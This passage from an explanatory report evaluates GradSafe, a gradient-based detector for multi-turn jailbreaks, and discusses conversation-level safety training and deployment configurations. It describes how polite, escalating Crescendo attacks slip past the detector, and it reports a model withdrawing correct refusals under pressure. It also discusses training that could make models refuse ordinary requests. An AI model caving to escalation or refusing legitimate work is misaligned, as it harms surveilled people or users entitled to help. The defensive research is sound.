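The method, GradSafe, borrows a calculation from training. A gradient shows how each of a model's internal numbers would have to change to make a particular output more likely. GradSafe takes a user's message, supposes that the model answers "Sure", and calculates the gradient for that answer. Harmful messages tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, and harmless ones don't. The detector's score is

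S(x) = cos(g(x), g_unsafe),

where g(x) is the gradient for message x and g_unsafe is the average gradient for a set of known harmful messages. Both cover only the internal numbers that best separate harmful messages from harmless ones. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation needs no reply from the model, so it can stop a request before the model writes anything.

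To apply this to conversations, the researchers joined several consecutive user messages and scored them together, then repeated this moving forward one message at a time. They used the highest score as the score for the whole conversation. They ran the detector on Llama 3.1 8B, using the human-written MHJ jailbreaks as attacks.

The detector separated attacks from harmless conversations much better when the harmless ones were artificial. With three messages scored together, it reached an AUC of 0.98 against 183 conversations that another model had written, mostly two-turn chats about subjects such as cooking and travel. (The AUC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Against 2,000 real chats from the WildChat collection, the AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations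 flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the real chats contained jailbreak text, so not every flag was a mistake, but a company could not use a detector that stopped so many conversations.

Reading more of the conversation made the results worse:

| User messages scored together | AUC | Attacks caught when 10% of harmless conversations are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 51% |
| Two | 0.79 | 42% |
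| Three | 0.76 | 40% |
| The whole conversation | 0.74 | 32% |

The researchers attribute this to dilution. Suppose a conversation has five messages whose gradients are equally strong. One gradient points exactly in the unsafe direction, and the other four point in directions unrelated to it and to each other. Their sum has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the unsafe direction, while the harmful message alone would have a cosine of 1. The real calculation uses the joined text instead of adding separate gradients, but ordinary messages can weaken the signal in much the same way.

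Dilution doesn't fully explain the results. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector did little better than guessing however many messages it was given, and it did best with the whole conversation. Husieva and Alvarez, who measured models' internal activity, had also found the clearest signal in the whole conversation. The difference may come from what each method measures. For example, GradSafe's reference direction comes from single harmful messages, so it might work poorly on conversations. But when the Louisville researchers built a reference from conversations instead, the results did not improve, although that trial had only 20 attacks.

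The most worrying result involves Crescendo, the attack that begins innocently and escalates. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the detector's AUC was 0.50 when it scored one message at a time and 0.31 when it scored three together. It rated the attackers' messages as less harmful than real people's ordinary chats. The messages were polite and rarely stated the goal, and the harmful content was in the model's replies, which the detector didn't read. Surveillance requests for categories, labels and tables would probably be just as hard to detect this way.

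Even the best result in the table would be hard to use. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then in 100,000 conversations the detector would catch 51 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,990 other conversations. Only about one flag in 200 would be correct. This might be acceptable if a flag only led to a second, more careful check, but not if it ended the conversation.

The researchers conclude that gradients can help with detection, but that developers should set thresholds using real conversations, adjust them for length, and test each model and type of attack separately. They recommend scoring single messages on Llama 3.1, but not necessarily on other models. Subtracting the effect of ordinary context did not improve the detector, nor did removing directions typical of harmless chats.

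### Training on whole conversations

Developers can also correct the core model, so that every product built on it benefits. Song and colleagues measured a sharp fall in successful attacks with X-Boundary, which suggests that this can work. But developers also need to know whether the model still answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything after the second turn would have an even lower attack success rate.

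Some failures can't occur in single-turn training. In a few influence tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 refused correctly, then withdrew the refusal under sustained pressure, often calling its earlier caution excessive. A training example that ends with the refusal doesn't teach the model what to do when the user objects.

Training on conversations raises the question of what to reward. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn models, write the general aim for a conversation of T turns as maximising the expected value of

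u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T,

where each u is the value of one turn, which can include its safety. If a grader judges each turn alone, this rewards a model for helping with every harmless-looking part of a surveillance project. The grader has to take the earlier turns into account, or give one mark to the conversation as a whole.

A single mark for a whole conversation does not show which answers training should discourage when the conversation fails. If training discourages all of them, the model also learns to avoid the first answer, which may have been appropriate. Over many conversations, this would teach the model to refuse ordinary requests for help with collecting or sorting information.

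Training on pairs of conversations could reduce the risk of a model becoming too suspicious of innocent users. Both conversations would begin with the same requests to organise posts. In one, the user would then reveal that the writers were activists who didn't know their posts were being organised. In the other, the user would describe a study that the writers had agreed to join. The model would get a full score only if it stopped helping in the first and continued in the second. Similar pairs with new subjects could be used to test the model. Anthropic's published over-refusal rates come from single-turn prompts, so they may not reflect excessive suspicion of an innocent user's fifth message.

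### Which configuration should count

A developer can reasonably argue that its model should be judged with the system prompt and monitors in place. Anthropic says that individuals mainly use Claude through claude.ai, which is why it considers changes to the claude.ai system prompt its most effective measures on self-harm. Most of these people never use the bare model that a score without those protections describes. Customers who build their own products also need different limits. For example, a newsroom that investigates networks of fake accounts may need help that a general chatbot should be slower to give.

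API customers, however, may add no such protection. After finding weaknesses in the core model on child safety and self-harm, Anthropic encouraged developers to add their own safeguards. It requires extra safeguards from organisations that serve minors, but other developers are free to add none. The results for Sonnet 4.6 also suggest that even developers who copy the claude.ai prompt might make some conversations worse.

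The critic's argument is stronger for surveillance than for self-harm. A person in distress doesn't usually choose an app for its weak safeguards, so the configuration most people use is a good guide to the risk, except for those using another company's app built on the API. Someone who wants to profile other people can choose the least protected route. If 95% of users were on claude.ai, the average user would be well protected, but a determined profiler could still use the same routes as the other 5%.

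A less determined misuser, such as a jealous partner, would probably use the chatbot already on their phone, so the claude.ai score matters for that kind of surveillance. An organisation that wants to sort thousands of people's posts needs to automate the work, so it would naturally use the API. Neither published configuration quite matches that case, because the core-model score leaves out the classifiers, probes and later review that Anthropic applies in production. The most useful additional figure would be the surveillance score for the API with no system prompt and all of those safeguards on.
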